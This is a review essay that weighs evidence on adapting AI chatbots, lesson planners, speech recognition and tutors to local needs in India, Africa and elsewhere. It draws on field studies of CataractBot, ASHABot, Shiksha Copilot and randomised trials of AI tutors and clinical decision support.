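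*Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) adds a version of the word error rate for farming, in which each word has a weight from 1 to 4. Ordinary words count 1, while terms for crops, pests and farming practices count 4. Suppose a farmer asks "what is eating my wheat" and the software transcribes "wheat" as "village", as some systems did in Hindi with *gehun* (wheat) and *gaon* (village). The ordinary error rate is one word in five, or 20 percent. The weighted rate is 50 percent, because "wheat" accounts for 4 of the sentence's total weight of 8.

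They tested ten systems on 10,934 recordings that farmers and agricultural advisers had made through FarmerChat between June 2024 and February 2025.

| Language | Lowest error rate | Lowest weighted rate | Google Speech-to-Text's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Google Speech-to-Text, 16.2% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13.3% | 16.2% |
| Telugu | Google Speech-to-Text, 33.2% | Google Speech-to-Text, 28.7% | 33.2% |
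| Odia | Microsoft Azure, 35.1% | Microsoft Azure, 29.8% | 70.7% |

Software chosen for its performance in Hindi alone would have got most of the words wrong in Odia. Even in Hindi, Google's system made the fewest errors overall, but its weighted error rate was 24.5 percent, nearly twice Gemini's. Newer systems have probably changed these rankings, so the test is worth repeating.

The weighted score is also imperfect. One of the most frequent "errors" in Hindi was writing *makai* when the farmer said *makka*, though both words mean maize. Someone who speaks the language has to notice such cases. The largest improvement came from keeping only the main speaker's words, because many recordings picked up other people talking nearby. This cut Gemini's error rate in Hindi from 53.5 to 18.5 percent and required no knowledge of farming.

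Local people therefore do most of their work while the team builds the test. An engineer can then run it on a new model without them. A smaller amount of local work continues because Chandrashekar and colleagues add to the list of farming terms as people transcribe more recordings.

### Two ways of asking an expert

CataractBot and ASHABot share the same underlying code, and both rely on people when the software fails. This arrangement worked much better in one than in the other.

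CataractBot answers questions on WhatsApp for patients at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bengaluru. Ramjee, Sachdeva and colleagues (2024) report in *CataractBot* that the software fetches three relevant passages from the hospital's documents and GPT-4 writes an answer from them. The patient receives the answer at once, with a question mark to show that nobody has checked it. The patient's doctor then taps a button to approve the answer or types a correction. If the doctor doesn't respond within three hours, the question also goes to a second doctor. Every evening a senior surgeon decides which corrections to add to the documents. In the version that Dennison and colleagues heard about in 2025, doctors reviewed every message before it reached the patient, so the hospital may have changed the procedure.

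*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) covers 24 weeks of the service, during which 318 patients and relatives used it. Staff took an average of 160 minutes to check an answer. They rated 65.6 percent of the bot's answers as accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.6 percent in the last four.

This figure comes closer than any other from these services to measuring what continued correction achieves. No uncorrected copy of the bot was run for comparison, so easier questions or more lenient doctors could explain part of the rise. It is also unclear how long the corrections would need to continue. Most added information missing from the documents, and a hospital that performs the same operation every day should eventually fill those gaps.

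Some corrections had little to do with local knowledge and would never have ended. One doctor approved an answer telling patients to wait ten days after surgery before washing their hair, and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions ended up in the documents. The bot then gave one or the other, or "10–14 days", and individual doctors kept changing the answer to suit their preferences. Patients also asked when their own surgery would take place, which the bot could not answer without access to hospital records. Staff left 25 percent of the answers to practical questions unchecked, compared with 1 percent of the medical ones. Sachdeva and colleagues think this is partly because corrections about a single patient would not save staff work later.

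ASHABot forwards only the questions it cannot answer to auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise the ASHAs and have 18 months of training. Because a nurse-midwife may also be unsure, at least three must agree before the bot passes on an answer. Ramjee and colleagues tested this for 107 days in rural Rajasthan with 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives. The bot answered 84 percent of the clinical questions itself and forwarded the other 264. It sent the nurse-midwives 6,915 requests, of which they accepted 1,491. They reached agreement on only 19 questions, and those answers took 59 hours on average. By then the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere. In some cases, according to Dennison and colleagues, the patient left without any guidance.

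Comparing 160 minutes with 59 hours exaggerates the difference, since approving an answer with one tap is easier than writing one and waiting for two colleagues to agree. But the doctors were also looking after their own patients and already answered questions in WhatsApp groups, while the nurse-midwives each covered several villages, were not paid for taking part, and worried about the extra work and being held responsible for mistakes. Dennison and colleagues connect these different circumstances with Toyama's argument that technology amplifies the capacity an institution already has. Their guideline about equal partnership is of little use to experts who have no time to take part.

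ASHABot improved more through thorough adaptation before launch and maintenance by a few people with time for it than through a large panel of busy local experts. Before the field study, Khushi Baby collected 197 questions that ASHAs often ask, found that the bot could not answer 76 of them, and added documents to fill the gaps. Later, staff who read the logs dealt with the LADO scheme.

In the courts that use LegalTranslateAI, by contrast, people remain involved because somebody must be responsible for even a flawless translation. Their work therefore does not show that the software lacks local knowledge. Professional translators use the software for a first draft and then do most of the work themselves. A judge must approve the result, which still carries a notice that it has no legal standing. The team has kept an older type of translation software, which gives it firmer control over legal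 terms than a newer language model would.

### What better models replaced, and what nobody could fix

Commercial models later outperformed PROMPTS's own Swahili model, but the developer whom Dennison and colleagues interviewed pointed out that waiting a year for them might have left hundreds of thousands of mothers without answers. This reasonably justifies the work, but only as a temporary measure. Several teams have drawn the same lesson and avoid expensive fixes for weaknesses that the next model may not have.

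This supports the view that better general models will close the gap, at least for basic fluency in a large language like Swahili. The evidence is weaker for Hausa and Xhosa, which mainstream models barely supported when the PROMPTS team began working on them. The labelled messages should also stay useful for longer than the models, since a team can use them to check whether a commercial replacement is better.

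The interviews also contain evidence against relying on continuing work with local communities. An expert on FarmerChat said that communities everywhere have words and explanations that only people in a small area understand, and that serving all of them was "almost impossible" for a service of that size, at least for now. Most teams settled for broader groups, such as Shiksha Copilot's regions of Karnataka. Even a permanent local team will spend its time on differences that affect many users, so speakers of the smallest dialects have to do most of the adapting themselves, as VetBot's farmers did.

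Cost is another limit. A Shiksha Copilot expert feared that reviewing lesson plans after every curriculum change could make the project unsustainable. If operators promise permanent local review and then run out of money, users may be worse off than with a simpler service that the operators can afford to maintain.

### What the users reported

In their own evaluations, the teams behind CataractBot and ASHABot mostly measured whether people liked the service. In the first CataractBot study, with 49 patients and relatives, 77 percent of those surveyed found the answers useful, appropriate and informative. ASHABot sent a short poll with a fifth of its answers, and users rated the answer helpful in 96 percent of replies. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports on five other farm-advice pilots in Kenya and Bihar. In a study of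 800 farmers, the pilots had a net promoter score of about 60, which is the share of people very likely to recommend a service minus the share unlikely to.

People who dislike a service tend to stop using it or never start, so figures like these often miss them. Of the 550 people the hospital signed up for the longer CataractBot study, 232 never sent a message. For ASHABot, the researchers interviewed only health workers who had asked at least ten questions. Those workers came to treat the bot as an authority, so when they called it helpful, they may have meant little more than that they believed it. Before the field study, two doctors checked samples of the bot's answers, and one rated their accuracy at 94 percent and the other at 85 percent.

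High satisfaction ratings also cannot show that patients recovered faster or that farmers lost less of their crop. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this for FarmerChat and call for field trials that measure harvests and losses. The ratings do not separate the value of continuing adaptation from the value of having any source of answers, since an ASHA whose supervisor is busy or impatient might welcome almost any bot that answers at night.

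### Who was not in the interviews

Dennison and colleagues chose the eight services and found their interviewees through personal contacts and unsolicited emails. Two of the four researchers had helped to develop CataractBot, ASHABot and Shiksha Copilot, but they took no part in the interviews, and the researcher who conducted them had few earlier ties to the interviewees. Still, the study had only 17 interviewees across the eight services, so much of what we know about each service comes from one or two people, who have good reason to think their own work was necessary. All the services are free and run by non-profits. A company that has to make a profit might decide sooner that a correction is not worth its cost.

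The researchers did not interview any of the farmers, patients, mothers or children who use the services, and teams can be mistaken about their own users. Dennison and colleagues report that elderly CataractBot patients preferred voice notes, partly because of their poor eyesight. But in the logs that Sachdeva and colleagues analysed, patients sent only 7 percent of their messages by voice, fewer than by typing or by tapping. The example shows why it helps to check interviews against records, although habits may have changed since and most of those patients had chosen English.

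A larger gap is that every service in the study was still adapting, so the study would have missed any that stopped after launch and still worked well. Testing whether continued adaptation helps would take fairly little effort. Teams could keep a copy of the service as it was at launch, put the same new questions to both versions a year later, and have experts mark the answers without knowing which version produced them. Swapping the latest model into the old copy would also show how much of any difference came from local work and how much from general progress in AI models.

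The teams worked on accuracy and obvious dangers, but Dennison and colleagues found that they gave no attention to caste, cultural and other identity-based biases because they lacked time and resources. Shiksha Copilot filters caste-related material, but this helps little because an answer can be biased without mentioning caste. A chatbot might, for instance, give less thorough advice to patients whose names or dialects suggest a low-status group. Each answer would look normal by itself, and the patient would have nothing to compare it with. Users and experts can correct only the mistakes they notice, so a service could run for years with a committed local team and still treat some users worse than others.

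## Studies of teachers who use AI

Interviews with the people who build a service reveal little about how others use it. For Shiksha Copilot, a larger study of teachers provides much of that information. *Shiksha Copilot* (Varuvel Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,043 teachers in 757 government schools in Karnataka between December 2024 and March 2025. It also covered 23 curators, the educators who checked lesson plans before teachers saw them. The researchers analysed the software's logs, interviewed 22 teachers, 17 curators and the four mentors who trained the teachers, and compared surveys that 406 teachers completed before and after. They had designed the tool themselves, so they were evaluating their own work.

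### How a lesson plan reaches a class

The process starts with the state's textbooks for science, mathematics, social science and English in grades 5 to 10. Software converts each page to text, splits it into passages of about 512 tokens, and indexes them by chapter. For a lesson on the reflection of light, the software retrieves the relevant passages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o writes from them.

GPT-4o drafts a list of learning objectives, which a curator corrects and extends. GPT-4o then uses the corrected list to write the plan in English, following the five phases that Karnataka's education department requires (engage, explore, explain, elaborate and evaluate). The plan is made up of blocks, such as an activity or a set of assessment questions, and a curator rates each block and edits it where necessary.

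The Sarvam model then translates the finished plan into Kannada. The team had trained it further on matching sentences from English and Kannada textbooks and on sample lesson plans that local teachers prepared. A second curator, who teaches in Kannada, corrects the translation, and the plan goes into a shared library. Teachers make their own copies and can edit them by hand. The organization that ran the project also gave 146 teachers features for rewriting plans with AI and asking a chatbot about them.

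### What the curators changed

Curators reviewed 7,744 English blocks and changed 314 of them, or 4.1 percent. Most of those changes affected only formatting, such as line breaks or bold type. They changed the content of roughly 92 blocks, 1.2 percent of the total, often to correct the answers to a multiple-choice question. In 26 Kannada plans, curators changed 94.4 percent of the blocks, nearly always because of the language.

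| | English plans | Kannada plans |
|---|---|---|
| Curated plans in the analysis | 965 | 26 |
| Blocks that curators changed | 4.1% | 94.4% |
| Changes that only affected formatting | 71% | 2.5% |
| Copies that teachers made | 4,064 | 1,480 |
| Copies that teachers edited | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Plans that teachers rated "very good" | 87% | 81% |
| Plans that teachers thought needed improvement | 11% | 18% |

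The English result is the best evidence in this study that a general model needs little local correction. But it excludes the learning objectives, which curators found superficial and had to edit extensively. For the lesson on reflection, GPT-4o had listed basic definitions but omitted image formation and the types of mirror. One curator, who had worked on 42 plans, thought that correcting the objectives required an expert teacher, while a regular teacher could spot the two or three small mistakes in a finished plan. So the curators had done much of their work before GPT-4o wrote the blocks that the researchers counted.

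The English figure also depends on who reviewed the plans. Some curators changed nothing and one changed 16.7 percent of blocks, and the differences between curators were larger than those between subjects. Only one curator checked each plan, so we don't know how many mistakes the more lenient ones missed.

The Kannada problems came mainly from translating too literally. The model wrote *samarūpate* (uniformity) where a mathematics lesson needed *samamiti* (symmetry), and used a word for glasses instead of one for mirrors. It also mixed English and Kannada, as in "oxygen *cakra*" for the oxygen cycle. Mathematics needed the most correction, with changes to 99 percent of blocks, probably because its Kannada terms are rare in everyday speech. These mistakes matter in a classroom because pupils' textbooks use different terms.

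The 94.4 percent figure makes the translations look worse than they were. A block counts as changed whether the curator replaced one word or rewrote all of it, and some changes simply followed convention, such as replacing "freedom fight" with the usual "freedom struggle". The sample is also small, at perhaps 200 blocks if the Kannada plans were about as long as the English ones. The translation model had only 2 billion parameters, so translations from a larger, more recent model might well need far fewer corrections.

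### Why teachers left the plans alone

Teachers made 5,542 copies of the curated plans and edited only 85 of them, about 1.5 percent. The plans double as official records, and the interviews suggest that teachers rarely edited them because a plan in the required format serves that purpose unchanged. The low edit rate may not mean that the plans suited nearly every class, or that teachers accepted whatever the software gave them. An English teacher with 18 years' experience explained that a lesson takes 10 to 15 class periods to teach, while the plan on file is one page long. Editing the file would have taken time without changing what happened in class.

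Teachers adapted the plans mostly in their heads. They chose the activities that suited their pupils and added material from training courses, colleagues and WhatsApp groups. Many probably also translated the plans, because all the teachers taught in Kannada but nearly three quarters of the copies they made were in English, partly because many plans had no Kannada version.

Practical obstacles may have discouraged editing too. Most teachers used the service on a phone, where changing a long document is awkward, and 61 percent created all their plans for the term in one sitting. Even the 146 teachers with chatbots started fewer than 200 conversations, mostly to get assessment questions and classroom activities.

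Almost all the evidence for this mental adaptation comes from teachers' own accounts. The researchers do not report observing lessons, so it is unclear how often teachers actually replaced unsuitable examples. Newer teachers tended to follow the written plan more closely than experienced ones, which fits Toyama's amplification argument.

Teachers were happier with how the plans handled geography than with how well they matched pupils' abilities. One science plan, for example, explained rusting through the salty air of coastal Karnataka, which the teacher found useful. Some plans used examples from parts of the state that pupils didn't know, but most teachers felt able to replace those. A harder problem was that material for beginners assumed number skills that one grade 6 class was still learning. A mathematics teacher said, "I would trust AI for geographical relevance", but did not trust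 it to teach effectively because it "doesn't know the background of my students". More knowledge about Karnataka would not fix this, because the AI lacked information about the children in a particular class.

### Time saved and ratings

Before the project, teachers typically spent 45 to 90 minutes preparing a plan for their records. With Shiksha Copilot, most needed less than 15. Some supervisors still insisted on handwritten plans, so their teachers used the AI's text as a reference while writing. In the surveys, teachers reported spending an average of 2.0 fewer hours a week on lesson planning. Their reported stress from teaching demands fell by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale.

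Shiksha Copilot probably did not save as much time as the surveys suggest. Teachers who used it on only one day reported saving 1.5 hours a week, but that group averaged only 2.6 plans. Even if each plan had saved 90 minutes, that would be about four hours over a ten-week term, or 24 minutes a week. Teachers who used it on several days averaged 9.8 plans, which would save at most 1.5 hours a week, but they reported saving 2.6. The plans may also have saved time that teachers used to spend looking for activities. However, the time of year could explain part of the reported savings, and only 39 percent of the teachers completed both surveys. Without a comparison group of teachers without the tool, we cannot tell how much of the savings it caused.

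Teachers rated 81 percent of the Kannada plans "very good", only six percentage points fewer than the English ones, even though curators had changed almost every Kannada block. This suggests that the curators fixed most of the language problems. But the teachers never rated the uncorrected translations, so the study does not show how much the curators improved them. Teachers also often complained that the plans had no pictures, a problem that had little to do with culture but made a lesson on parallelograms hard to follow.

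### Reviewing 4,800 plans for each state

Dennison and colleagues report that teachers had to review about 800 lesson plans for each grade. Across six grades, that is 4,800 plans for each state that uses the service, every time the curriculum changes. The 965 English plans in the Karnataka study are about a fifth of that number.

The total workload depends on how much correction each plan needs. Neither study reports how long a review takes. If checking a good plan takes 15 minutes and correcting a poor translation takes an hour, one person working 40 hours a week would need 30 weeks (1,200 hours) to check 4,800 good plans and more than two years (4,800 hours) to correct 4,800 poor translations.

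For the English plans, curators would spend most of this time looking for rare mistakes. At eight blocks per plan, a state's 4,800 plans contain about 38,500 blocks. If the study's rate held, roughly 460 of those would need content changes. A project short of money could check all the multiple-choice answers and only a sample of everything else. This would not work for the Kannada plans, because curators had to change nearly every block.

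If a newer model could bring the Kannada error rate close to the English one, most of the burden would disappear, along with much of the case for a large permanent team of reviewers. The project could easily test this by translating the same 26 plans with a current model, mixing them with the versions curators had already corrected, and asking other Kannada teachers to edit both without knowing which was which. If the teachers changed the corrected versions almost as much as the new translations, most of the edits would reflect personal taste.

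Even with better translation, someone would still need to write new objectives when the curriculum changes. But if a change affects only a few chapters, the project can review only the plans for those chapters. A few experienced teachers with time set aside might be able to do that.

### A chatbot with little local adaptation

Teachers in Sierra Leone have used TheTeacher.AI, a WhatsApp chatbot that its developers adapted much less. *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (Choi, Garrod and colleagues, 2023) examines its first months, when 193 teachers in 122 schools sent it 6,900 questions.

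The developers had instructed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to use short, simple language and to remember that many teachers lack technology. To test the effect, they first removed these instructions and asked the model 40 times for a grade 6 geography lesson on climate change. In 40 percent of the answers, it suggested digital whiteboards, PowerPoint or online resources. GPT-4 rated how well the answers suited a school with few resources, and the average rose from 4.35 out of 10 without the instructions to 7.83 with them. The test covered only one question and no Sierra Leonean teacher rated the lessons, but the instructions evidently fixed the most obvious problem, which was suggesting technology that many teachers lack.

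*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) then covers 17 months of use, during which 469 teachers sent 40,350 questions. The instructions still did not mention Sierra Leone. About 69 percent of the questions asked for facts or explanations, which a general model can usually provide, and 11 percent were about lesson planning and assessment.

The researchers also had 25 teachers rate answers to 100 of these questions. Each answer came from either the chatbot or a web page that Google returned for the question, and the teachers did not know which. The teachers found inaccurate information in 10 percent of the chatbot's answers and 31 percent of the web pages, and rated the chatbot 1.1 points more helpful on a five-point scale. The web pages were a low standard for comparison, since only about 2 percent of the search results came from Sierra Leonean sites.

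This is good evidence that a simple adaptation can be enough for general questions in English, Sierra Leone's official language, but much weaker evidence about local questions. The raters came from around the world, so most would not have noticed an example that didn't suit a Sierra Leonean class. To protect confidentiality, the researchers also replaced three questions that named people, places or organizations in the country. Those were probably among the questions where local knowledge mattered most.

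In the study by Björkegren and colleagues, the share of teachers using the chatbot fell from 70 percent in their first month to about 25 percent by their seventeenth. A local team might have slowed this decline, for instance by adding the national syllabus, but many apps lose users this way. The researchers did not test a version supported by such a team, and they do not report why teachers stopped using the chatbot.

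For many teachers, access and training were more immediate problems than cultural fit. The developers presented the chatbot to 1,000 primary teachers at a government workshop in April 2023. Only about half had WhatsApp numbers, and 131 had used the chatbot by July. Choi and colleagues found that many beginners asked very broad questions, such as how to teach maths, and needed help making them more specific. In the later study, the few teachers with a bachelor's degree used the chatbot more than twice as much as the others, though the difference was not statistically significant.

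### Gaps that teachers could not close

Teachers in Karnataka received plans that curators had already corrected, but a teacher who uses a general chatbot has to correct its output alone. Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands*, interviewed 30 teachers who often use such tools, ten each in South Africa, Taiwan and the United States. They use "cultural distance" to mean the gap between a model's default output and what a teacher's classroom needs, judged by how much work it takes to close. This differs from the cultural distance that researchers calculate from a model's answers to values surveys.

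Xiao and colleagues sorted the teachers' accounts into three levels of distance. Distance is low if small edits make the output usable, and medium if the teacher has to prompt repeatedly, rewrite the output or draw on their own knowledge. It is high if several attempts produce nothing usable, or if there is nothing the teacher can try. The table shows how many teachers described each situation.

| Distance | Task or obstacle | South Africa | Taiwan | United States |
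|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Writing to parents and pupils | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Low | Designing engaging activities | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Middling | Writing assessment questions | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Middling | Designing activities that use local culture | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| High | Language or tradition missing from training data | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| High | Rules that block the request or the tool | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A special education teacher in Taiwan gave an example of low distance. She had to tell a parent that an autistic child would be changing schools and didn't know how to put it. ChatGPT suggested letting the child visit the new school and play there a few times first. She followed the advice, and the child accepted the change more quickly than she had expected.

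An English teacher in South Africa found AI vague about local culture, so she had to add her own comparison with Zulu customs on marriage and divorce to a lesson on Shakespeare. The result was usable only because she knew how her pupils were growing up.

American teachers also reported moderate cultural distance. One found ChatGPT's questions too easy for high school, while another got algebra for her third graders. Some of what Xiao and colleagues call cultural distance may therefore be an ordinary mismatch between the material and the class. Teachers would still have to adapt material to their classes even if the AI knew their country better, as the mathematics teacher in Karnataka pointed out.

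The high-distance cases matter more to the argument about collaboration, because the teachers could not solve them alone. One South African teacher wanted to explain ideas in Sepedi, the home language of most of his pupils. ChatGPT's answers made no sense and were sometimes in Sesotho, a related language. After several attempts, he went back to English.

A kindergarten teacher in Taiwan was preparing material about two Indigenous dishes of raw meat marinated with millet. They have different names in different villages, and one is marinated for less time. ChatGPT did not recognize the difference. When Xiao and colleagues searched for the names, they found almost nothing. The teacher usually asks village elders about such things, and said that accurate AI would save her from consulting the community every time.

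These two gaps have different remedies. A better general model may learn Sepedi from existing text and speech, without help from the teacher who gave up. Somebody would have to record the dishes before a model could learn about them, but perhaps only once. Neither case shows that work with local communities would have to continue indefinitely.

Other gaps arise from decisions by companies or authorities. Another primary teacher in Taiwan found that ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, refused to answer some questions about Taiwan. A Texas teacher's school had banned AI. A South African teacher who wrote to Meta AI in Afrikaans saw it begin an answer, then delete it and replace it with an apology. Xiao and colleagues group this case with languages missing from training data, but a product restriction seems at least as likely because the chatbot had started to answer. Only Meta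 could lift such a restriction, though local experts could report it.

The study cannot show how common these gaps are. Xiao and colleagues looked for teachers with an interest or experience in the cultural side of AI, who may notice more mismatches than others. But the teachers were also frequent users, and less persistent people would probably have given up sooner. The levels describe the tools these teachers had at the time, since a newer model could move a task from one level to another.

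### Different ideas of what a lesson is for

A model could get every local fact right and still plan a lesson that a teacher considers irrelevant. Adejoro, Anuyah and colleagues studied teachers' priorities in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Perspectives on AI Education*, interviewing six middle school teachers in Nigeria and six in the United States. Each teacher read two essays in which pupils imagined the future of AI, then discussed the pupils' expectations and worries. The researchers interpreted the answers through Ubuntu, an African philosophy often summed up as "I am because we are", which treats a person's well-being as inseparable from the community's.

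The Nigerian teachers mostly talked about family, community and practical problems such as farming and public health. The American teachers put more emphasis on creativity, personal development and future careers. A lesson planner that always linked science to pupils' careers might therefore suit the American teachers better, even if all its facts were correct.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Twelve teachers are too few to represent two countries, and the Nigerians all came from relatively well-resourced urban schools. Many of the Nigerian pupils' essays were about farming and community problems, so the teachers' comments may partly reflect what they had just read. Adejoro and colleagues chose Ubuntu as their framework in advance, so the study does not test whether Ubuntu explains the difference better than other factors such as income or school policy.

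The teachers did not adapt any AI output for the study, but some of their remarks are relevant to the problem. One Nigerian teacher said that pupils who looked things up on tablets needed longer or more specific searches to find material about their own area. Others wanted teaching materials in Yoruba and Igbo, and wanted teachers to have a say in AI policy. Only two of the six Nigerian teachers already used AI or similar technology in class, compared with all six Americans.

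### Who does the unpaid work

Varuvel Dennison and colleagues conclude that fitting lessons to a place is a continuing process, not a one-time design task. This is clearly true of teaching, since good teachers adapt printed textbooks too. But it doesn't follow that teachers and developers have to keep working together. The teachers in Karnataka made most of their changes without the developers, and considered the remaining gaps in local detail fairly minor. Their experience shows that teachers still have to be capable to use an AI lesson planner well.

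The best argument for collaboration in these studies is that much of the teachers' work duplicates what other teachers have done. Grants paid for the curation in Karnataka, but teachers adapted the plans themselves as an unpaid part of their job. If the 26 Kannada plans in the analysis were the only ones available, teachers copied each of them an average of 57 times. Dozens of teachers may therefore have had to replace the same unfamiliar example without knowing what the others had done. Many said they wanted to share activities that had worked, but the software only let them edit their own copies. Some replacements suit only one class, so sharing would not have saved all of this work.

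During the study, Shiksha Copilot met only some of the conditions for sustained collaboration. Curators had funding and could change the plans, and the developers added a tool for creating question papers after teachers asked for one. But teachers had no regular way to get corrections they made in class into the shared library. It is also uncertain whether the grants will last as long as the service.

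Varuvel Dennison and colleagues suggest collecting corrections through networks that teachers already belong to. India has nearly 70,000 cluster resource centres, which hold regular meetings for teachers. Collecting corrections this way would make better use of what teachers know, but it could also give them another unpaid task. One teacher in the study worked at a school where three people taught seven classes. In Sierra Leone, many teachers are not paid at all. Relying on busy, unpaid experts had already worked badly for ASHABot. It might be more realistic for teachers to flag an unsuitable example with one tap and for a paid curator to replace it.

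## Trials that measure results for users

Shiksha Copilot's teachers reported saving two hours a week, but the study had no comparable teachers working without the tool over the same months. A randomised trial creates such a group by using a lottery to decide who gets the tool. The two groups should then be similar on average in every other way, including ways nobody measured, such as motivation. If the groups are large and one does clearly better, the likely reason is the tool or something that came with it.

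Trials of AI tools often assign whole classrooms, clinicians or villages because, for example, pupils in the same class would share what a chatbot told them. This makes the results less precise. Pupils with the same teacher tend to do well or badly together, so a trial that assigns 1,700 pupils by classroom, across 48 classrooms, provides much less information than one that assigns 1,700 pupils individually.

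### Reading an effect size

Exams differ between countries, so researchers usually report gains in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.

effect size = (average score with the tool − average score without it) / standard deviation

Suppose pupils in ordinary classes average 50 marks on an exam, with a standard deviation of 12, and pupils with an AI tutor average 53.1. The effect size is 3.1 / 12, or about 0.26. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 60 percent of the pupils in ordinary classes score below 53.1. The tutor has therefore moved a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

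Some researchers convert effect sizes into years of schooling, which sounds more impressive. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports an effect of this size in Sierra Leone and equates it to 1.2 to 1.7 years of learning in low- and middle-income countries. The number of years is high mainly because pupils in these countries usually learn so little in a year. The conversion implies that a normal school year adds only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, or two to three marks on the invented exam.

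### AI tutors in Sierra Leone, Nigeria and Ghana

The trial in Sierra Leone ran from October to December 2025 in 12 government-supported schools and enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classrooms. A lottery within each school and grade gave half the classrooms Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini app that mostly asks pupils questions instead of giving them answers. Pupils used it in pairs during two of their four weekly maths periods. The other classrooms kept their ordinary lessons, and both groups had the same number of maths periods.

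The effect was 0.258 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488. A typical pupil could have moved up to between the 51st and 69th percentiles. This estimate adjusts for pupils' earlier scores because the Gemini classrooms happened to start slightly behind. Without the adjustment, it is 0.216 and not statistically significant. The gain came entirely from grade 8, where the effect works out at 0.35, while in grade 7 it was slightly negative. Only 16 of the classrooms were in grade 7, so chance may explain some of the difference, but the average result may not hold for younger pupils. Google has an interest in the outcome, though an outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

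Gemini had almost no local adaptation. Teachers attended one day of training, where they learned to mention the pupils' grade and Sierra Leone in their prompts, and received no coaching afterwards. Teachers in the ordinary classrooms had the same training, so the training alone cannot explain the gain. Google replaced the underlying model six weeks into the trial, and nobody adapted the new one. This result counts against the strongest claim for collaboration, that an AI service is of little use without continuing work between its developers and local people.

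Local people still did a lot of the work. Teachers set the objectives, wrote the opening prompts and led a class discussion after each session. A local monitor in every school charged the devices and fixed technical problems. Google and Fab AI consider the teachers' contribution as essential as Gemini's, but the trial didn't test this, because no pupils used Gemini without the teachers' help. A ministry that wanted the same result would have to pay for a device for every two pupils and probably for someone to maintain the devices. Maths also depends less on local knowledge than, say, a lesson on food.

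An earlier trial in Edo State, Nigeria, also used a general model. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reported on a six-week after-school programme in which first-year senior secondary students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. The trial took place in nine public schools, according to VoxDev. The content followed the Nigerian curriculum and a teacher coordinated every session (World Bank presentation, 2025). The effect was 0.31 standard deviations, which the World Bank's *People-centered AI in education* equates to about 1.5 to 2 years of schooling.

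That figure probably overstates how much English the students learned from the AI. The test in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* combined English with questions about AI and digital skills, and six weeks with Copilot should improve scores on those questions even if a student's English doesn't improve. The sessions were also after school, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time with a teacher.

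*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024), a study of a maths tutor in Ghana, has a similar problem. Rising Academies, which runs schools there, built the tutor, Rori, to work over WhatsApp. Pupils in grades 3 to 9 used it for two 30-minute sessions a week during study hall, while the comparison group had only their regular maths lessons. Rori's users got about an hour more maths a week over the eight months between tests, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of the AI from that of the extra practice. Rori was built locally, but its curriculum is fairly universal because its 500 or so short lessons follow an international set of maths standards.

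Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, note that many trials test customised tools or compare AI with another active teaching method, so their effect sizes do not measure the same thing. They tested ordinary ChatGPT on 211 American undergraduates with equal study time. Access to ChatGPT raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations on the same day and by 0.21 a week later, when nobody could use AI. The trial in Sierra Leone had no such later test, so we don't know how long its gains last.

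But customising a tool can matter a great deal. *Verified, not generated* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high school maths students in Turkey. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved the students' practice work but harmed their exam results once they lost access. A restricted version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm. This supports involving teachers in the design, but they could have written those hints once, before launch. Some of the benefit may also have come from withholding the answers, which requires no local knowledge.

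### Who gains most

In Sierra Leone, stronger pupils gained more than weaker ones, as Toyama's amplification argument predicts. The effect rose by 0.195 for each additional standard deviation in a pupil's starting score. A pupil who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below it gained about 0.06.

Reading ability did not explain this pattern. Pupils who read English better at the start did not gain significantly more, although Google and Fab AI suspect that reading is one of the barriers for weaker pupils. If reading is not a barrier, translating the tutor into a local language might help these pupils less than expected. They may instead need a teacher who notices that they are lost, or easier questions at first.

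In a trial in Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave some entrepreneurs an AI business mentor. *Verified, not generated* reports that the mentor had no effect on average because high performers did better and low performers did worse. One possible reason is that the advice suited local conditions poorly, but weaker entrepreneurs may also have been less able to tell which suggestions suited their business. If so, a standing local team could help by filtering the advice, though the trial did not include one.

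### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the notes as the officer types them and comments on the diagnosis and treatment. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a trial that assigned 103 officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients over 12 weeks in 2025.

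The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had AI Consult and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic saw 23 percent of the patients in the AI group but only 9 percent of the others. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

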